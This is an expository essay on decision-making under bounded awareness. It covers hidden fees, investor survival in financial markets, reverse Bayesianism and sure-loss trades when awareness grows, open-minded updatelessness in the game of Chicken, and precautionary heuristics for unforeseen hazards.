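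Studies of shipping charges in eBay auctions support the same conclusion. Blake and colleagues cite Hossain and Morgan (2006) and Brown and co-authors (2010), who found that buyers respond more to the list price than to the shipping cost. Online bidders are almost certainly aware that a seller might charge for shipping, but they seem to give the charge too little weight when they compare offers.

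Revealing a fee late does not always increase sales. Blake and colleagues describe a study by Dertwinkel-Kalt and co-authors of more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema. When the cinema showed the surcharge for 3D films only at checkout, more people began a purchase, but more also dropped out when they saw the full price, and the two effects cancelled out. A customer buying a particular film ticket can easily abandon the purchase. Blake and colleagues reply that StubHub's users could also go back with a click, and that revealing fees late still had a large effect on them.

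Surveys suggest greater ignorance, but they do not distinguish it from unawareness either. Gabaix and Laibson cite a finding that only 3 per cent of people buying an inkjet printer claimed to know what printing would cost them. In a survey of 2,000 mutual fund investors that Heidhues and colleagues cite, only 18.9 per cent could give any estimate of the expenses of their largest fund. A printer buyer who does not know the price of ink may still know that she will have to buy some. Asking her whether she has thought of ink does not show whether she was unaware of it, because the question itself makes her aware.

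The bank customers who learn to avoid fees are perhaps the closest match to unaware buyers, since some of them may never have thought of a fee until they paid it. But paying a fee also reminds people of one they had forgotten. The evidence supports the claim that firms profit from charges buyers neglect, but it does not show how many of those buyers had never thought of the charge.

### Investors who cannot tell some states apart

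An investor in a large financial market can lose money by misjudging the odds, even if no one hides a charge from her. According to a well-known argument, this is how markets get rid of poor judgement, as traders with inaccurate beliefs gradually lose their wealth to traders with accurate ones. Lawrence Blume and David Easley proved a version of this in 2006. If investors are equally patient and can trade on every possibility, only those whose beliefs are closest to the truth survive, meaning that their consumption does not shrink to nothing.

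The usual measure of how far beliefs are from the truth is the Kullback-Leibler distance. For each state, it takes the logarithm of the true probability divided by the believed one, and then averages these logarithms using the true probabilities. Suppose that each year brings a boom or a slump with equal probability, and an investor puts the chance of a boom at 0.6. Her distance is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.02.

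If all investors have logarithmic utility, so that each doubling of consumption is worth the same to them, her consumption falls behind an accurate investor's by about 2 per cent a year. After a century, the ratio of her consumption to the accurate investor's is typically about an eighth of what it was at the start.

Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2020) ask in *Financial Market Equilibrium with Bounded Awareness* whether markets eliminate investors with limited awareness in the same way. Their investors have the coarse kind of awareness, and each holds only assets that pay the same in all the states she lumps together. An investor who does not distinguish booms from slumps can buy a bond that pays 1 in both, but a share that pays only in a boom makes no sense to her.

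This restriction can protect the less aware investor. Suppose that slumps are equally likely to be short or long. The less aware investor treats all slumps alike and correctly gives them a total probability of 0.5. A second investor gives slumps the same total probability but distinguishes the two kinds and thinks that four slumps in five are short, so she makes mistaken bets on how long a slump will last. The distance of her beliefs from the truth is about 0.11, while the less aware investor's is zero. If a third investor also distinguishes the two kinds and has the right odds, the second investor's consumption almost certainly shrinks towards zero and the less aware investor survives.

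Guerdjikova and Quiggin prove that drawing finer distinctions never brings an investor's beliefs closer to the truth if her beliefs about the coarser events stay the same. The distance between her beliefs and the truth over the finer states equals the distance over the coarser events plus the average distance within those events, which cannot be negative. If investors can be ranked so that each one's awareness includes the next one's, and all their beliefs are correct, they all survive. An investor who is both less aware and less accurate than another vanishes.

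More aware investors can sometimes survive in a market even if their beliefs are less accurate than those of less aware investors. If the economy's total output differs between a short slump and a long one, investors who cannot tell the two apart will not hold assets whose payoffs reflect the difference. The market clears only if someone holds those assets, so the investors who are aware enough to hold them stay in the market.

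### How they affect prices

Investors with limited awareness also affect prices, because others have to carry the risks they will not take. Suppose that total output is 120 in a boom and 80 in a slump, and the two are equally likely. Half the population does not distinguish booms from slumps and has a steady combined income of 50. The other half receives the remainder, 70 in a boom and 30 in a slump. Everyone has logarithmic utility.

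If everyone were fully aware, a claim that pays 1 in a slump would cost 0.6 and a claim that pays 1 in a boom would cost 0.4. When half the population is unaware, the prices are 0.7 and 0.3, because aware investors have so little in a slump that they value extra income then very highly. A share in total output pays 100 on average. Its price falls from 96 to 92, which raises its average return from about 4 per cent to nearly 9 per cent, while a bond that pays 1 in either state still costs 1.

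Prices here depart further from the true odds than they would under full awareness, even though nobody's beliefs are wrong. Guerdjikova and Quiggin connect this with the equity premium puzzle, which is that shares have historically earned more than bonds by a wider margin than standard models can easily explain. Their model gives the right direction for the effect, but they do not estimate its size from market data.

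Investors in the model trade only once, at the start. Guerdjikova and Quiggin say the main results carry over to repeated trading as long as awareness stays constant. But Quiggin has also said that it is an important assumption that the market opens only once, and has described the case with retrading as very complicated and still unfinished.

### When limiting investors to what they understand helps

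Suppose one investor from the unaware half, with an income of 50 units in either state, learns to tell booms from slumps. Her trades are too small to affect prices. She can now buy and sell claims at 0.3 and 0.7, but she has to form her own view of the odds. The last column uses the true probabilities to show the steady consumption that would be worth as much to her as the result of her trades.

| Her probability of a boom | Consumption in a boom | Consumption in a slump | Equivalent steady consumption |
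|---|---|---|---|
| Does not distinguish them | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 83.3 | 35.7 | 54.6 |
| 0.7 | 116.7 | 21.4 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 133.3 | 14.3 | 43.6 |

With accurate beliefs, she gains about 9 per cent. At 0.7 she breaks even, and at 0.8 she would have been better off never learning the difference. Guerdjikova and Quiggin derive the general condition for logarithmic utility and a steady income. Greater awareness helps her only if her beliefs are closer to the truth than market prices are, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence.

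In an economy whose total output never varies, prices have no overall risk to reflect. If everyone else has accurate beliefs, an investor with a steady income can then lose only by trading on mistaken ones. Guerdjikova and Quiggin show that such an economy does best, judged by the true probabilities, when each investor distinguishes only those states about which she has correct beliefs. If everyone became fully aware and someone got the odds wrong, the resulting bets would make the economy less efficient. For an investor with a steady income, the conclusion still holds when total output varies a little.

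This result depends a good deal on the assumptions that each investor is right about every distinction she makes and that at least one investor would be wrong about any finer one. An investor who could form accurate beliefs, like the one in the second row of the table, would lose some valuable opportunities under the same restriction.

Guerdjikova and Quiggin conclude that "don't trade assets you don't understand" is ecologically rational for everyone except the most aware and best-informed investor. An investor can follow this rule when an asset's payoffs puzzle her, but it does not help if she has left a state out of her model and so sees nothing puzzling. If she has never conceived of a slump, a share that pays more than a bond in every boom looks to her like a better bond. She puts all her money into it, and if it pays nothing in a slump, the first slump ruins her. The survival results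 do not cover this investor, because they hold only if everyone gives each event a positive probability. The hotel guest who compares room prices is in a similar position, since she too believes she understands what she is buying.

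## Exploiting an agent as its awareness grows

A seller who keeps quiet about a possibility profits from the buyer's unawareness of it, but he can also profit by telling her about it at the right moment. He sells her a ticket, mentions a possibility that makes the ticket worth less, and buys it back at the lower price. His profit depends on how she changes her probabilities after the announcement. *Lost in objective translation* (Vierø, 2022) cites work by Ozbay from 2007 on strategic disclosure in games where a player's announcements can make an opponent more aware.

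### Reverse Bayesianism

The usual rule for learning, conditionalisation, shortens an agent's list of possibilities. When she learns that one of them is false, she drops it and scales up the others in proportion, as Grant and Quiggin do when they delete a possibility from the full model. Awareness growth makes the list longer. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule that runs the same adjustment backwards. When new possibilities appear, the relative probabilities of the old ones stay fixed:

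new P(A) / new P(B) = old P(A) / old P(B).

An agent who gave A and B 0.5 each, and who now gives C 0.2, therefore gives A and B 0.4 each.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from conditions on choice. The main condition is that discovering new states does not change an agent's preference between two options that pay the same as each other in every new state. For example, suppose an agent is indifferent between a ticket on A and a ticket on B, and then hears of C. Both tickets pay nothing in C, so she is still indifferent between them and must still think A and B equally likely.

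The theory covers several kinds of discovery. Europeans discovered a new consequence of an old activity when syphilis arrived. Physicists discovered a new action when they found they could produce energy with a nuclear chain reaction. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. They already knew about yellow fever, but not that this practice helped spread it, because the water bred the mosquitoes that carried the disease.

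In this theory, a state specifies what every available action would lead to, so two actions with two possible consequences give four states. Adding a third consequence raises the number to nine, and each of the four old states loses the same proportion of its probability to the five new ones. Adding a third action instead splits each old state in two and divides its probability between them. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson call the addition of new possibilities expansion and the splitting of old ones refinement. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the theory to discoveries that also rule out some of the old states.

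Reverse Bayesianism does not determine how much probability the agent should give to C. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this, and note that ordinary Bayesian theory does not determine an agent's initial probabilities either. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, fill the gap by assuming that the result of one action is independent of the result of another. An agent who knows how likely the newly discovered results are can then work out all her other probabilities. But she still needs a source for those likelihoods, and a seller who is about to buy his ticket back would like her to think C likely.

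### A sure loss in two trades

Suppose an agent conceives only of A and B and thinks them equally likely. She buys a ticket for 100 that pays 100 in either case, so she believes she is certain to break even. The seller then tells her about C, in which the ticket pays nothing. Her probabilities become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so she now values the ticket at 80 and sells it back to him at that price. She has lost 20 whatever happens, although she obeyed reverse Bayesianism.

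The table compares her result with what she would have got by keeping the ticket.

| State | Probability | Net result if she sells it back | Net result if she keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | −20 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | −20 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | −20 | −100 |
| Average | | −20 | −20 |

The ticket is worth 80 in the full model, so selling it back for 80 is not a second mistake. She took on an average loss of 20 when she paid 100, and the second trade only makes that loss certain. If the seller had kept quiet, he would still have gained 20 on average, but he would have gained 100 in C and nothing otherwise.

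Disclosure can also earn him more than silence. His certain gain from disclosure is 100 times the probability she gives to C, whereas silence earns him, on average, 100 times the true probability. If he convinces her that C has probability 0.5, she gives A and B 0.25 each, which still obeys the rule, and sells the ticket back for 50. She loses 20 by paying 100 for a ticket worth 80, and another 30 by selling it back for 50. Filiz-Ozbay's insurer similarly profits when he names a loss and lets the customer overestimate it.

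The trade also works in reverse when the omitted possibility is good. Suppose she owns a ticket that pays 100 in A, nothing in B and 200 in C. She sells it for 50 before she has heard of C and buys it back for 80 afterwards. She then owns the same ticket and is 30 poorer.

A seller who knows of many such possibilities can reveal them one at a time. After disclosing C, he charges the agent 100 for a ticket that pays 100 if A, B or C occurs. He then mentions D and buys the ticket back at the lower price she now puts on it. A naive agent does not grow wary, because at every stage she believes she is now aware of everything.

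### Whether the loss shows that she is irrational

Philosophers often treat a sure loss as a sign of irrationality. David Lewis used this idea to defend conditionalisation, arguing that an agent who plans to revise her beliefs in any other way will accept bets, some now and some later, that together lose money whatever happens. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* (2022), applies this argument to changes in awareness. He finds that an agent avoids a sure loss of this kind if and only if her present probabilities are a weighted average of those she might come to have under her plan for revising them, a condition he calls the Weak Reflection Principle.

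The ticket buyer seems to violate it, because she gives "A or B" probability 1 before the disclosure and 0.8 afterwards, and 1 is not an average of numbers below 1. But the seller might have said nothing, and then her probability would have stayed at 1. If her plan allows for that, her present probabilities are a weighted average, with all the weight on his staying silent. She is certain to lose only because he decides whether she hears about C and chooses his trades accordingly.

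Pettigrew himself considers the principle "slightly toothless". An agent can respond bizarrely to one discovery and still satisfy it if she would respond to another in an equally bizarre way that balances the first. He also sees a difficulty with the idea of a plan. An agent can decide in advance how she would respond to a piece of evidence, but she cannot plan a response to C without already thinking of C. One could treat the plan as a disposition she has without knowing it, or as a device for judging her behaviour from outside, but either way she could not have inspected and corrected it before buying the ticket.

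In a classical Dutch book, the bookmaker needs to know only the agent's prices, but the ticket seller needs to know of C, so nobody with only the buyer's model could have designed his trades. An insider can exploit a fully aware investor in much the same way. If he sells her a share for 100 the day before bad news comes out and buys it back for 80 the day after, she has lost 20 whatever the share does next, even if she had considered such news and given it a reasonable probability. She may have been careless not to ask why he was selling, but her probabilities were coherent.

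When an investor prices a share correctly, good and bad news balance out on average, so she has no reason to expect its price to fall. But a ticket that pays in every possibility the agent knows of can only lose value when she discovers another. If she expects to make such discoveries, she can foresee that 100 is too much, even though she cannot foresee what she will discover. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that agents can often predict that their awareness will grow, and they offer a Dutch book argument for a principle they call Awareness Reflection. Such an argument counts against a sophisticated agent who expects her valuation to fall and pays 100 anyway. The naive buyer expects no such fall, so her loss shows that her model was incomplete and that the seller knew it.

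### What she should do once she has heard

Even if the buyer was not irrational to pay 100, she might seem irrational to sell for 80 something she has just bought for 100. Pettigrew answers a similar objection about accuracy. Suppose someone changes her probability of rain from 0.4 to 0.8 without any new evidence. If we measure inaccuracy by the squared distance from the truth, she would have done better to hold 0.6 at both times:

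| Weather | Total inaccuracy of 0.4, then 0.8 | Total inaccuracy of 0.6 both times |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 |
| No rain | 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

Pettigrew denies that this makes the change irrational. By the time the agent makes it, she can no longer choose to have held 0.6 from the start, and staying at 0.4 would be better only if it does not rain. Similarly, once the ticket buyer has heard of C, she cannot take back the 100 she paid. She can sell the ticket for 80 or keep a ticket worth 80.

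She could avoid the certain loss by refusing to revise, because she would still value the ticket at 100 and would not sell it for less. But she would still be exposed to bets on which she can lose and never gain, like the separate tickets on A and B that an opponent sold her for 50 each in the earlier example. Pettigrew finds an argument from such bets slightly less compelling than one based on a sure loss, but he still thinks an agent who discovers that she is exposed to them should treat this as a reason to replace her probabilities.

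An agent who ignores C therefore avoids losing 20 in A and B but loses 100 in C. Since she still values such tickets at 100, she will also keep buying them at that price.

### Discoveries that change the old odds

The two-step ticket trade does not depend on reverse Bayesianism, but the rule limits what the seller can achieve. Under the rule, if a discovery only adds possibilities, every bet that pays solely in the old ones falls in price by the same percentage. The seller therefore cannot use the discovery to raise the price of a bet on A or to change its price relative to a bet on B. Several counterexamples suggest that a rational agent's beliefs will sometimes change in the ways the rule excludes.

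In one of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she said she was working late, and he becomes convinced that the two are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which he had not considered. He now thinks an affair is less likely relative to the possibility that they are just warm friends. Reverse Bayesianism would keep the ratio of those two probabilities fixed, but the new possibility gives him a good reason to change it.

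Anyone who can foresee such a change can profit from it. Suppose the man gives "warm friends" a probability of 0.1 before he hears about the party and 0.7 afterwards. A bookmaker who knows of the party pays him 10 for a ticket that pays 100 if they are warm friends. The bookmaker then mentions the party and sells the ticket back for 70, so the man loses 60 whether or not they are warm friends.

Defenders of reverse Bayesianism could say that his awareness first grows, which leaves the ratio unchanged, and that he then learns something that alters it. Steele and Stefánsson reject this division as artificial, because nothing happens to him that would count as a separate piece of learning. The distinction makes no difference to the bookmaker, since the ticket costs 10 before the conversation and 70 after it on either account.

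Refinement also produces counterexamples, including one that Anna Mahtani devised and Pettigrew retells. A woman staying at a friend's flat hears someone singing in the shower. She thinks it equally likely to be the landlord or her friend Bob, a tenant, so she gives "the singer is a tenant" a probability of 1/2. She then realises that Bob may share the flat with another tenant. If the rule applies to all these propositions, "landlord", "Bob" and "a tenant" must all remain equally likely. But if "a tenant" is no likelier than "Bob", the other tenant has zero probability of being the singer.

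Applying the rule only to the most specific possibilities on the agent's original list avoids this result. Pettigrew's own counterexample targets that version. In it, someone who knows nothing about her friend Jan's politics assigns probability 1/3 to each of "liberal", "centrist" and "conservative". She then discovers that liberals divide into classical liberals and ordoliberals. She may reasonably assign 1/4 to each of the four positions, since she would have done so had she known of them at the start. The probability of "liberal" then rises from 1/3 to 1/2, while that of "conservative" falls to 1/4.

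The rule would have protected Jan's friend here. When a discovery only splits old possibilities, an agent who obeys this version of the rule keeps all her old probabilities, so nobody can profit from a change in the price of her old bets. Jan's friend does change her probabilities. A bookmaker who knows nothing about Jan can therefore use a word the friend doesn't know to make money from her. He buys a ticket on "liberal" from the friend for about 33, explains what an ordoliberal is, and sells the ticket back to her for 50.

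Pettigrew accepts that some arguments for conditionalisation, extended to refinement, support the agent keeping her old probabilities. But these arguments use her old probabilities to calculate how good her new ones can be expected to be, so they apply only if she still trusts the old ones. She can learn from a discovery that she would have started with different probabilities had she known more, and she is then free to abandon her old ones. The effect is usually local. For example, learning of a new political category may unsettle her views about Jan but not about the number of white rhinos left in the wild.

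Steele and Stefánsson conclude that the ratios should stay fixed only when the new possibility provides no evidence about the relative likelihood of the old ones. They also consider a weaker rule, under which the agent's new probabilities, given that one of the old possibilities is true, must equal her old probabilities. They reject this rule for refinement but leave open whether a rational agent can violate it in expansion.

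### Evidence from experiments

There is little experimental evidence on how people revise their beliefs after unforeseen discoveries. Chakravarty and colleagues cite a 2021 working paper by Becker and co-authors that reports experimental results consistent with reverse Bayesianism. They also cite an objection by Chambers and Hayashi (2018), who show that when the discovery is a new consequence, the theory does not uniquely predict how people choose among the actions actually available to them.

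Results that fit the rule do not necessarily count against its critics, because Steele and Stefánsson also expect the ratio of the old possibilities' probabilities to stay fixed when the surprise has no bearing on them. An experiment could separate the two views by revealing something that is evidence for one old possibility over another, such as the surprise party. It could also measure exploitation by offering participants trades before and after the surprise, and varying whether they had been caught out in earlier rounds.

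### Commitments made before a discovery

The ticket buyer reconsiders after a disclosure because nothing binds her to her earlier valuation. Sometimes an agent gains by binding herself, and the other side then has a reason to tell her something that will make her reconsider. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* examines this problem using the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each either swerves or drives straight on. The driver who visibly commits first wins, and the paper warns that this may lead advanced AI systems to rush into commitments before they have thought of everything relevant.

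In its version, Alice plays against a predictor who moves first but perfectly foresees her response and chooses what is best for himself. She gets 0 if he swerves and she dares, −1 if he dares and she swerves, and −10 if both dare and crash.

Once the other player has dared, Alice does better by swerving than by crashing, so if she decides at that point, she swerves. He foresees this and dares, so she gets −1. She does better by fixing a policy in advance, meaning a choice of action for each thing she might observe. If her policy is to dare whatever he does, he foresees that and swerves, and she gets 0. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best from the outset and follows it whatever she then observes.

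Now suppose that some predictors are "crazy" and dare whatever Alice's policy is, and that she assigns probability p to meeting one. If she always dares, she gets 0 against a normal predictor and −10 against a crazy one, so her expected payoff is −10p. If she swerves whenever he dares, both types dare and she gets −1. She should therefore plan to swerve if p is above 1/10.

The difficulty arises when Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She commits to always daring and expects the predictor to swerve. If he dares instead, her surprise leads her to think of crazy predictors, and she has to decide whether her commitment still holds.

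A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and dares. An open-minded agent works out what probability she should have given to crazy predictors at the outset, had she thought of them. She then switches to the policy that would have been best given that probability, as long as it fits what she has already done. She does not treat the predictor's daring as evidence about whether he is crazy. She dares if the probability is at most 1/10 and swerves if it is higher.

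A normal predictor can exploit this. He foresees that if he dares, Alice will think of crazy predictors and swerve, so he dares. Crazy predictors are a real possibility, but he isn't one. Alice gets −1, though he would have swerved if she had been certain to ignore the discovery.

### The price of not being exploitable

The Center also defines an agent who is open-minded except where this would expose her to such exploitation. In those cases, she keeps to a policy she found acceptable before the discovery, which in this game means always daring. Suppose Alice decides that she should have given crazy predictors a probability of 0.2.

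| Policy | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve after the discovery | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −2 |

Always daring leaves Alice 1 better off against four predictors in five but 9 worse off against the fifth. The Center therefore accepts some exploitability and argues that the alternative gives too much weight to avoiding it. If Alice endorses her revised probabilities and wants the best policy by them, she has to accept that a normal predictor will sometimes take advantage of her.

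Being unexploitable harms an agent most clearly when she meets a crazy predictor. If she is certain to dare, a normal predictor never dares against her. So when she sees her opponent dare, she can work out that he is crazy and that daring will make them crash, but her policy still requires her to dare. Closed-mindedness may also leave her without a policy, for example if she discovers a rule that forbids the action she had planned.

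The argument for open-mindedness depends on the revised probability being reasonable. The Center gives the unrealistic example of an agent who assigns the two types equal probability because she has no reason to favour either. If only one predictor in a hundred is crazy, she would lose 0.1 on average by always daring, but because she thinks the probability is 1/2, she swerves and loses 1. A normal predictor gains from her overestimate much as the ticket seller gains when the buyer overestimates the probability of C.

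Refusing to reconsider helps Alice against a normal predictor because he chooses his move in response to her policy. The same refusal would not deter the ticket seller from making the sale. If he knew the buyer would ignore anything he told her about C, he could not buy the ticket back cheaply, but he would still gain 20 on average by selling it to her for 100.

An open-minded agent may still decide to become closed-minded from some point on. The Center suggests that she would need at least one of three reasons: reconsidering takes too much computation, she expects future discoveries to lead her to beliefs or preferences she does not now endorse, or others respond better to an agent who will not reconsider. For example, a fixed policy may be easier for an opponent to simulate, and so a more effective commitment. But she can weigh these reasons using only the possibilities she has already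 thought of, and the earlier she commits, the fewer she will have thought of.

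## Rules of caution for possibilities one cannot name

When the ticket seller tells the buyer about C and buys his ticket back at 80, she learns that C exists and that her model was incomplete when she felt sure of it. The second lesson matters for the next ticket she considers, because its seller may be keeping quiet about something else. Grant and Quiggin argue that such experience can give an agent good reason to doubt her model, and that she can act on the doubt to defend herself by following rules that exclude certain actions, without having to name what she fears or give it a probability.

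### Reasons to doubt a model that looks complete

A player in one of Grant and Quiggin's games cannot doubt her restricted model from within, so Grant and Quiggin turn to induction, which generalises from past cases. They define historical induction as supporting a proposition for a player if she believes it was true at some earlier point and does not believe it was ever false.

Grant and Quiggin apply historical induction to the sentence "there is something of which I am unaware". Their Proposition 4 states that if a player has discovered at least one new possibility during the game, historical induction supports the sentence for her. She can see that she once lacked a possibility that she now considers, so the sentence was true then. A counterexample would be an earlier moment at which she knew that she had missed nothing. Grant and Quiggin argue that she never has such knowledge, because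 she can only compare an old model with her present one, which may also have gaps. They liken this to the philosopher Larry Laudan's argument that the success of a scientific theory is no evidence of its truth, because so many successful theories have turned out to be false.

A player can also learn about the limits of her own model from other people. In Proposition 5, one of two players believes that the other's model omits something. Induction over others then supports the claim that her own model omits something too. The share buyer, for example, can see that the owner has never thought of the innovation, and she has no obvious reason to consider herself better placed than he is. The support is thin because it generalises from a single case. Grant and Quiggin also allow for exceptions, since a player who can handle more complicated problems than her opponent may conclude that only he has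 missed something.

Proposition 5 helps least against the best-informed opponents, because it applies only if she can see a gap in the other side's model. If the owner has thought of both the innovation and the lawsuit, and she knows he has thought of the innovation, she sees no gap. He is a more dangerous partner than an owner who has overlooked the innovation, but he gives her less reason to worry. Her only grounds for caution are then her own past surprises.

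Neither proposition gives her a probability that something is missing. One surprise is enough to support the sentence, and a long period without surprises afterwards does not remove that support. By this standard, nearly every adult has grounds to doubt nearly every model. Grant and Quiggin accept that such reasoning could be paralysing if taken to an extreme, so they also need a reason for an agent to stop doubting.

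### Problems simple enough to trust

The statistician Leonard Savage used the term "small world" for a limited problem that a person can analyse on its own. Grant and Quiggin point out that nobody can be aware of everything, but that a decision-maker needs to be aware only of what affects her expected payoff from this point on. If, in her experience, unforeseen possibilities have always come to her attention at least three moves before they took effect, and the game she now perceives will end within three moves, she has inductive grounds for thinking that she has considered everything relevant.

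Grant and Quiggin's Small World Principle generalises this. A player should treat herself as aware of everything relevant, and maximise expected utility, whenever the rest of the game as she perceives it is no more complex than some fixed threshold. They don't specify a measure of complexity, but they require it to be zero at the end of the game, to fall as the player moves, and to rise as she becomes aware of more.

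The principle is weak because she measures only the complexity of the game she perceives. The more her model omits, the simpler the problem looks, and the more readily she trusts her model. The ticket buyer perceives one decision and two states, so any threshold that let her trust even the simplest gamble would also let her pay 50 for a ticket worth 20. The principle suits a builder pricing his fiftieth garage, because he has long experience of much the same problem. It is much less suitable when someone else has chosen the problem and has a reason to make it look simple.

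Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, ask a related question, which is when a restricted model leads to the right choice regardless of what it omits. They find two conditions that are jointly sufficient. The overlooked matters must contribute to utility separately from the ones she considers, in a specific mathematical form, and they must be statistically independent of them. Let x be the utility from what she considers and y the utility from what she has overlooked. The form is

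total utility = x + y + kxy,

where k is a constant and neither part can reverse the ranking of outcomes in the other. If k is zero, she does not need independence.

Suppose a homeowner choosing flood insurance has overlooked a possible tax refund, and that she would pay the same amount to avoid a given gamble however rich she was. If the refund is unrelated to floods, it does not affect which policy is best for her. Grant and Quiggin call their conditions "quite stringent", and the ticket buyer's problem does not meet them because state C changes what the ticket itself pays.

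### Rules that exclude actions

Grant and Quiggin propose awareness-based heuristics for problems that seem too complex for a player to trust her model of them. A player using such a heuristic excludes some of the plans she perceives, then maximises expected utility over the rest. What she excludes can depend only on the game she perceives and on her judgement about whether she is aware of everything relevant. Naive maximisation is the limiting case in which she excludes nothing.

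A rule of this kind does not change the ticket buyer's probabilities. If she follows an awareness-based heuristic, she can decline to buy while still thinking that A and B are equally likely. Some other proposals would change them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes one that gives more weight to evidence of serious harm than to evidence of safety, and reports the criticism that this would distort people's beliefs over time.

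To judge such rules, Grant and Quiggin adapt ecological rationality from the psychologists Daniel Goldstein and Gerd Gigerenzer. In Goldstein and Gigerenzer's standard example, a person guesses which of two cities is larger by picking the one she has heard of. This works where people mention large cities more often than small ones. In a game with unawareness, a rule is ecologically rational if its expected payoff in the full model is at least as high as that of naive maximisation or some other stated rule. One unlucky result therefore does not count against a rule. Grant and Quiggin suggest thinking of a good rule as advice from a fully aware person to someone who can follow the rule but could not solve the full problem.

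### A project with an unnamed hazard

Their main application is the precautionary principle, a much-disputed guide to environmental policy. A version that campaigners and scientists drew up at the 1998 Wingspread Conference calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment even when scientists have not fully established cause and effect.

Grant and Quiggin apply it to their example, in which the decision-maker can commission a study before approving or rejecting a project. In an illustration that fits their assumptions, approval brings a benefit of 10 and the study costs 1.

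| Nature's choice | Probability | Damage if she approves | Hazard the study would report | In her model at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High damage | 0.08 | 150 | High | No |
| No damage | 0.32 | 0 | High | No |
| Low damage | 0.12 | 20 | Low | Yes |
| No damage | 0.48 | 0 | Low | Yes |

The study identifies the type of hazard but does not predict whether damage will occur, because the chance of damage is one in five with either type.

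A naive decision-maker considers only the last two rows, which she rescales to 0.2 and 0.8. She expects approval to yield 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6. In her model, the study could not change her decision and would only reduce this to 5, so she approves without it. In the full model, she gets

10 − 0.08 × 150 − 0.12 × 20 = −4.4.

A sophisticated decision-maker starts with the same figures, but she remembers bad surprises from similar decisions. Grant and Quiggin draw her decision tree with extra branches for moves by Nature that she cannot specify. The payoff from approving on one of those branches is a question mark, while the payoff from rejecting is 0, or −1 after a study, whatever Nature has done. She can therefore see which options depend on what she may have missed.

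The strong form of Grant and Quiggin's precautionary principle applies when she has a secure option, whose result does not depend on surprises. She must then exclude every plan open to unfavourable surprises, meaning any plan that past experience suggests could do worse than the secure option because of something she has not considered. Rejecting the project without a study is secure and yields 0, which is 4.4 better than the naive plan. But the strong form also rules out the study, because a bad discovery would leave her with −1. Grant and Quiggin find it perverse that a precautionary principle should stop her from studying the project.

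Their modified form lets her keep a plan that is open to surprises if she can add a fallback that limits the loss. She commissions the study, approves the project if nothing new turns up and rejects it otherwise. With probability 0.6, the study reports the hazard she expected, and approval yields 6 − 1 = 5. With probability 0.4, it reports the high-damage hazard. Approval would then yield 10 − 0.2 × 150 = −20 before the cost of the study, so she rejects the project and loses only 1. On average she gets

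0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−1) = 2.6.

A fully aware decision-maker would choose the same plan.

### When the two principles pay

Suppose that the secure option yields 0 and that historical induction supports the existence of unfavourable surprises. By Proposition 1 in Grant and Quiggin, the strong form is then ecologically rational if and only if the naive plan yields less than 0 in the full model. This follows because the strong form replaces the naive plan with the secure one. The decision-maker can infer from past surprises that her plan is exposed, but not whether the harm is large and likely enough to outweigh the 6 she expects to gain.

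Proposition 2 compares the two forms. Write V for the value of the naive plan in her own model, c for what the fallback costs her if there is no surprise, and s for the most she can lose if there is one. In the example, V is 6, while c and s are both 1. A fallback qualifies only if V − c is greater than s. If an unfavourable surprise has probability π, the modified plan yields at least

(1 − π) × (V − c) − π × s.

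This is positive whenever π is below 1/2, because the larger amount then also has the larger probability. The modified form is therefore ecologically rational relative to the strong form if an unfavourable surprise is less likely than not. In the example, the probability π that the study reveals the high-damage hazard is 0.4. The probability of the damage itself is 0.08.

Grant and Quiggin conclude that the strong form is better only if her model is so poor that a surprise is more likely than not. Even then it may not be better, because with a study that costs 1, the modified plan has a positive value for any π below 5/6. That limit comes close to 1/2 only when the study costs nearly 3, half of what the project seems to be worth.

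The decision-maker cannot estimate π herself, because induction from past surprises gives her no well-defined probabilities. Grant and Quiggin therefore treat her willingness to pay for a cheap study as a rule of thumb rather than the result of a calculation.

Other readings of the precautionary principle deal with different problems. Under maximin, an agent picks the option with the best worst outcome, so she has to know what the outcomes are. If the low damage were 8 instead of 20, the worst result of approval in the decision-maker's model would be a gain of 2, and maximin would lead her to approve, however bad the hazard she had overlooked. *The precautionary principle as a heuristic patch* (Kaivanto and Kwon, 2015) treats the principle as a correction to the 5 per cent threshold that scientists commonly use for accepting a result, which stays fixed however the harm from intervening by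 mistake compares with the harm from wrongly failing to intervene. This correction also concerns a hazard that someone has already thought of.

### Whether precaution forbids everything

Sunstein (2002), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that strong versions of the principle lead "in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment, so a rule against creating risks forbids regulating, not regulating, and everything in between. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they see only some of the risks. For example, they notice losses more than forgone gains, and they tend to assume that nature is benign.

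Grant and Quiggin avoid this result by applying their principles only where a secure option exists. Where there is none, their rule excludes nothing. A secure option may still carry known risks, to which the decision-maker has already assigned probabilities. Suppose that rejecting the project means keeping an old plant whose well-documented accidents cost 2 a year on average. She can include that 2 in her calculation, and keeping the plant can still be secure. Sunstein shows that every option carries risks, but the principle would forbid every option only if each also carried unforeseen possibilities.

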